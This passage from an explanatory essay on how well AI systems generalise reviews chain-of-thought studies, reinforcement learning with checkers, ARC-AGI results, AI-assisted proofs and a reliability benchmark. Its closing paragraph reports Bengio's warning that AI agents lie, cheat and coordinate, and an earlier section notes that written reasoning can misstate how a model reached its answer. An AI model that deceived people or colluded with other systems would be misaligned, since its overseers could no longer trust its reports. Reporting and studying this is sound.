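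Training on more made-up data can't remove the need for assumptions. CausalPFN's training assumes no hidden confounding, so its estimates could be wrong if healthier people were more likely to take a drug and nobody recorded their health. The benchmark satisfies this assumption, but researchers can't confirm it from an ordinary table of data. Do-PFN's training includes cases with hidden confounding, which is meant to make the network report more uncertainty when it can't determine the effect.

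The training mixture limits these networks too. Stith and colleagues cite a finding that some of them give biased estimates, probably because the treatment groups in their synthetic training data weren't unequal enough. They also cite a 2025 study of an early transformer that infers causal graphs from tables. The transformer did poorly on kinds of causal structure missing from its training data, and training on more varied structures helped.

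## Reasoning in steps before answering

TabPFN and the other networks in the last section turn a prompt into an answer in one pass. Since 2024, the leading language models have written out their reasoning before answering, sometimes at great length. Like Bengio's system 2, this chain of thought is slow, sequential and made of language. But Bengio also expected system 2 to cope with unfamiliar situations by recombining familiar knowledge. Whether written reasoning does this seems to depend mostly on which steps the model has been trained on.

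### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar problem

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) uses a translation example to explain why written steps can help with a task that is missing from the training data. Suppose a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has seen no examples that pair English with German. Translating English directly into German is a new task for the model, but if it writes the French first, it has practised both steps.

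They also proved a limit on the error. Suppose a problem takes T steps, and let pᵢ be the chance that the model gets step i wrong when everything before it is right. Until its first mistake, the model is exactly where a correct solution would be, so

chance of a wrong answer ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T.

With nine steps and a 1% chance of error at each, at least 91% of the answers will be right. Liang and colleagues state the result in terms of the training loss. A wrong step always has a loss of at least (log 2)/k, where k is the number of tokens in a step, and this gives

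loss on the whole problem ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (loss on step 1 + … + loss on step T),

where B is the largest loss a token can have. The multiplier in front doesn't grow with the number of steps, though the sum does. Nothing in the formula requires an example of the whole problem.

The formula requires the steps of the new problem to come from the same distribution as the steps in training. If they don't, Liang and colleagues have to add a penalty for each step. Writing out the steps therefore still relies on the i.i.d. assumption, but applies it to single steps instead of whole problems, which makes it much easier to satisfy.

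Software around a model can also split the problem. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that supply a model's prompts and carry out its commands. In one design, the Recursive Language Model, a long document stays in a file. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of the model and combines the replies. Each call gets a short, ordinary prompt even if the document is far longer than any in training.

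Zhang and colleagues trained this system on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its scores on the short ones. The same language model without a harness often scored higher on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. Some of the training also carried over between subjects, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

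They describe each call as "locally in-distribution", a phrase they apply loosely to any prompt the model can answer reliably. This makes the explanation a little circular, because success counts as evidence of familiarity. However, on one task where the answers to the smaller questions were known, they confirmed that the model answered those questions about as accurately in long documents as in short ones. They also call the system neurosymbolic, and a network that writes programs to manage its own work is close to the hybrid Marcus wanted.

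### Practice with a checker

Developers mainly use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach models to reason. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks each final answer, so nobody has to write out the correct steps. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts and less likely to produce the text of the failed ones.

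Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, use a version in which each attempt gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Here rᵢ is 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong, μ is the average of rᵢ over all the attempts, and σ is the average distance of rᵢ from μ. The standard version divides by the standard deviation instead. If two of eight attempts are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.375, so each right attempt scores 2 and each wrong one scores −0.67. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

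The model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. A fixed collection of problems becomes less useful as the model masters it. Faro and colleagues instead used a program that keeps generating new problems, with more of the kinds that the model gets right only some of the time. In one puzzle, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the program can make the task harder by supplying more or larger numbers. With long training on a task called Dice, this method scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the alternatives.

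The training distribution is even harder to define for a reasoning model, because it includes the model's own successful attempts, some of which may not resemble anything a person has written, and it shifts as the model improves. Training on these attempts also gives the model practice in joining steps, which ordinary text often skips.

### A "brittle mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

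The models were right every time on combinations from the training data. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible pairs (replace–replace, replace–move and move–replace) and tested them on the fourth, move–move. Only 0.01% of the solutions were right, because the models almost always got the final answer wrong even though their written reasoning was always correct. In training, every pair that began with a move had ended with a replacement, and Zhao and colleagues think the models reproduced the most similar pattern from their training.

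Another test had the opposite result. After training only on replace–move, the models answered every move–replace problem correctly, but their written reasoning was always wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so a model could follow the wrong steps and still reach the right string. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were matching patterns. They also cite earlier experiments in which the final answer often stayed the same after researchers corrupted or removed a model's written steps. In those cases, the written steps aren't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

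Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often because they added or dropped letters to make four. However, adding a tiny amount of the missing data, about 15 examples in every 100,000, quickly repaired the failure on new combinations.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. They support this with a theorem much like the 2009 bound, but the theorem only gives an upper limit on error, which rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. The actual error need not rise with it, so their conclusion depends on the experiments.

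### Longer chains and new combinations

Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Their tasks applied chains of operations to sequences of six symbols. There were five operations: reversing the sequence, substituting symbols, duplicating them, removing duplicates, and rotating the sequence. They trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with about 4 billion weights, on short chains and tested it on longer ones. Some versions learned to write out every step, while others learned to give only the answer.

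| Training data | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Single operations | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Chains of 3 | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Chains of 3 | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
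| Chains of 3 and 5 | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

They also left one operation out of all the longer chains in training, so it appeared there only on its own. This is close to the "jump" test in SCAN. With written steps, accuracy on chains of nine ranged from 66.7% when the missing operation was duplication to 87.1% when it was reversal. Without written steps, the figures for these two operations were 3.4% and 5.5%.

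### What explains the difference?

The biggest difference between the two studies is probably in which wrong rules their training data excluded. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on three pairs of operations, and the rule "after an opening move, always replace" fitted those pairs as well as the intended rule did. Marcus's example with binary numbers had the same problem, because the last digit was always 0. Liang and colleagues used five operations in many orders, which made such shortcuts much less useful. They kept one operation out of the longer chains but included it by itself, so the model could still learn what that operation did.

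Pretraining may also have helped, since ordinary text contains many lists of instructions to follow in order. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on their letter problems and reported the same general trends.

The content of the written steps also matters. At every step, Liang and colleagues' model recorded the current sequence and the remaining operations, so the rest of the problem always looked like a shorter problem of the same kind. Removing this record from the format reduced average accuracy on chains of seven from 85.4% to 67.6%, but barely changed it on chains of three.

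Even the successful models lost accuracy faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. The model trained only on single operations solved 91.8% of the chains of three. If its steps had stayed equally reliable, it would have solved roughly 77% of the chains of nine, which are three times as long, but it solved 22.3%. The individual steps must therefore have become harder as the chains grew, perhaps because the training data had no long lists of remaining operations. Training on chains of three and five removed most of this loss.

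Neither experiment varied these factors in a way that shows how much each contributes. Together, the experiments suggest that calling step-by-step reasoning a "mirage" is too strong. Writing out steps lets a model solve problems well beyond those it was trained on if it has learned the steps separately from the contexts they usually appear in, but helps little otherwise.

### Practising skills or whole tasks

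Both groups trained their models mainly on worked solutions, not by reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reinforcement learning on small programming exercises. A simple exercise gives the model the list 1, 2, 3 and asks it to insert 4 at position 2, counting from 0, which produces 1, 2, 4, 3. A compound exercise adds two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which produces 2, 5, 4, 3.

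Some models trained only on simple exercises and others only on compound ones, with the same number of training steps and a reward only for the right final answer. Training on compound exercises improved performance on them and mostly maintained or improved performance on simple ones. Training on simple exercises often didn't improve performance on compound ones. The gap was widest when a problem split into branches that the model had to bring back together. Models trained on the simple parts performed those parts almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the longer compound problems quickly fell to nearly zero.

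This agrees with Liang et al.'s finding that single operations are a poor substitute for short chains. He et al. give two reasons: small errors add up over a long solution, and the intermediate results in a compound problem may differ from the starting points in simple exercises. On this view, combining skills is partly a skill that needs its own practice, as Lake and Baroni had argued about made-up languages.

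He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions. Models that learned from worked solutions did well on problems of the size they had practised but much worse on larger ones, while the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning fell less. That may be one reason reasoning models have done better than the small experiments would suggest. But even the models trained on compound exercises did much worse on the longest branching problems.

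### Puzzles built to be new

The ARC-AGI tests are among the best-known attempts to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. François Chollet designed them so that knowing the answers to earlier puzzles would help little. In the first two versions, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the third version, ARC-AGI-3, as a test of whether an agent can adapt to new interactive environments. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting.

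AI systems have now largely mastered these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% on private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special setup, a provider adapter.

The setup makes a large difference to the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2, scored 62.7% with a standard harness that lets it carry forward any notes it selects. With the provider adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026). A low score may therefore mean that the software around the network uses it poorly, rather than that the network lacks an ability.

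These scores are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can only repeat what they have memorised, but weaker evidence that a system could handle any kind of change. Like Lake and Baroni's languages, each puzzle is a new task from a fairly familiar family, and developers can practise on published examples. Faisal also attributes the progress partly to symbolic reasoning, which sounds more like Marcus's position, and to adapting the system during the test, which Bengio called k-shot generalisation.

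### New proofs

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain by familiarity, because nobody had solved the problems before. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

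That same day, the Fields medallist Tao (2026) described related work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had used AI extensively. They proved blowup for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out friction. Their proofs allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. They used a method from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying waves to a flow. The slower parts of the flow then amplify these waves until they dominate. Earlier work had needed a rougher outside force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster extended the method to a smooth one.

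Three further results followed in November, which Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks by how well people understand them so far:

- Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved blowup for the Euler equations without any outside force, and wrote a proof that people can read.
- Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. Their general strategy is clear, but the written proof needs more work.
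- Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement with deep consequences for prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Tao's comments suggest that at least some of these proofs recombine known ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof follows what Tao calls "one of the expected paths". It numerically builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then uses established theory to show that an exact solution lies nearby. From a very early look, the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis appears to draw heavily on modern work in two areas of mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Mathematicians will need time to find out whether it also contains a new idea.

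Bengio asked for systems that recombine what they know in unfamiliar situations, and the Turing lecture accepted that even people can do this only within familiar patterns. By this standard, the checked proofs are about as clear a success as anyone could have asked for. Someone could object that recombination doesn't count and that the model never went beyond its training distribution, since each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. But hardly any human proof would meet that stricter standard either.

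The proofs don't show what a model can do alone, because mathematicians chose the problems and sometimes guided the work. De Toffoli and Duede note that OpenAI's announcement set off a debate over how much people and machines had each contributed.

The other qualification is more important for Bengio's claim. In mathematics, a system can fail any number of times as long as it succeeds once, because a checker can reject the failures. A network that reads X-rays at a new hospital has no such checker, so its average error over all patients matters more than its best answer.

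### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tests this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

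The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with several tries they could solve every family of question variants. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The best model scored 92.4% on this stricter measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

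Some of the drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions aren't a fair sample of easy tasks. Still, people would expect a system that can help to settle a Millennium Prize Problem to count mugs correctly every time. The result is relevant to distribution shift because the variants alter a question slightly without making it harder for a person.

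Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. Other recent tests also found weaknesses in perception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best score for counting was 27.5%, and the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed 16% of the questions on every try. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of the puzzles websites use to block bots. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of the failures, most often because the model misjudged depth. Even on puzzles that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, 35 of the 63 failures began with a perception error.

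This pattern almost reverses the one Bengio described in 2019, when deep learning was good at perception but lacked reasoning. The strongest models now reason well enough to produce new mathematics, and many of their remaining mistakes on simple tasks come from misidentifying what is in a picture. Written reasoning can't easily correct these mistakes, because if a model's first sentence describes the scene wrongly, every later step starts from a false premise. In *TuringSpace*, models also misread the results of their own actions.

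It isn't clear how many of these mistakes come from a change in distribution, because developers rarely disclose enough about the training images for anyone to tell whether a particular arrangement of mugs was unusual. A model that misses one question in 30 on ordinary pictures has a different problem from the one Bengio described, even if users see the same unreliability.

### Sutskever and Bengio on the remaining gap

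In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models still generalise dramatically worse than people, and that this seemed to be a very fundamental problem. One of his examples was a coding model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second but brings back the first. He also compared models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours, does well, and goes on to have the better career.

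Sutskever offered these observations without measurements. The results of 2026 show that a system which has practised far more than any person can solve problems that no person had solved. They don't show that it could have learned as much from as little practice as a person needs, and they are little evidence of how reliable it is on ordinary work. Sutskever's complaints about learning efficiency and reliability therefore still seem reasonable, and the one about reliability fits the results of Humanity's First Exam.

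Bengio's view of the gap has shifted since 2023. In a blog post that March, he and Edward Hu still argued that larger language models wouldn't be enough. They wanted to separate a model of how the world works from the network that draws conclusions from it, and to use scale mainly for that network. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, Bengio wrote in the *Financial Times* in November 2024 that AI now had a chance of soon closing the gap with human reasoning. He had long regarded the lack of internal deliberation as one of AI's main weaknesses. OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding deliberation. The model's success supports Bengio's view that scale alone wasn't enough, though it didn't require the causal graphs or separate modules he had proposed.

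By September 2026 Bengio was writing mostly about the dangers of AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he explains that models learn to "talk" to themselves before answering by practising on problems with checkable answers, and adds, "This looks like reasoning." He describes a trained model as searching for actions that achieve its goals, and writes that a larger model, trained longer, "searches better". In 2019 he had asked whether bigger models and datasets would be enough for human-level AI. In the 2026 post he warns that lying and cheating could become more serious as models become more capable. He still wants developers to train AI differently, but here his reason is safety.
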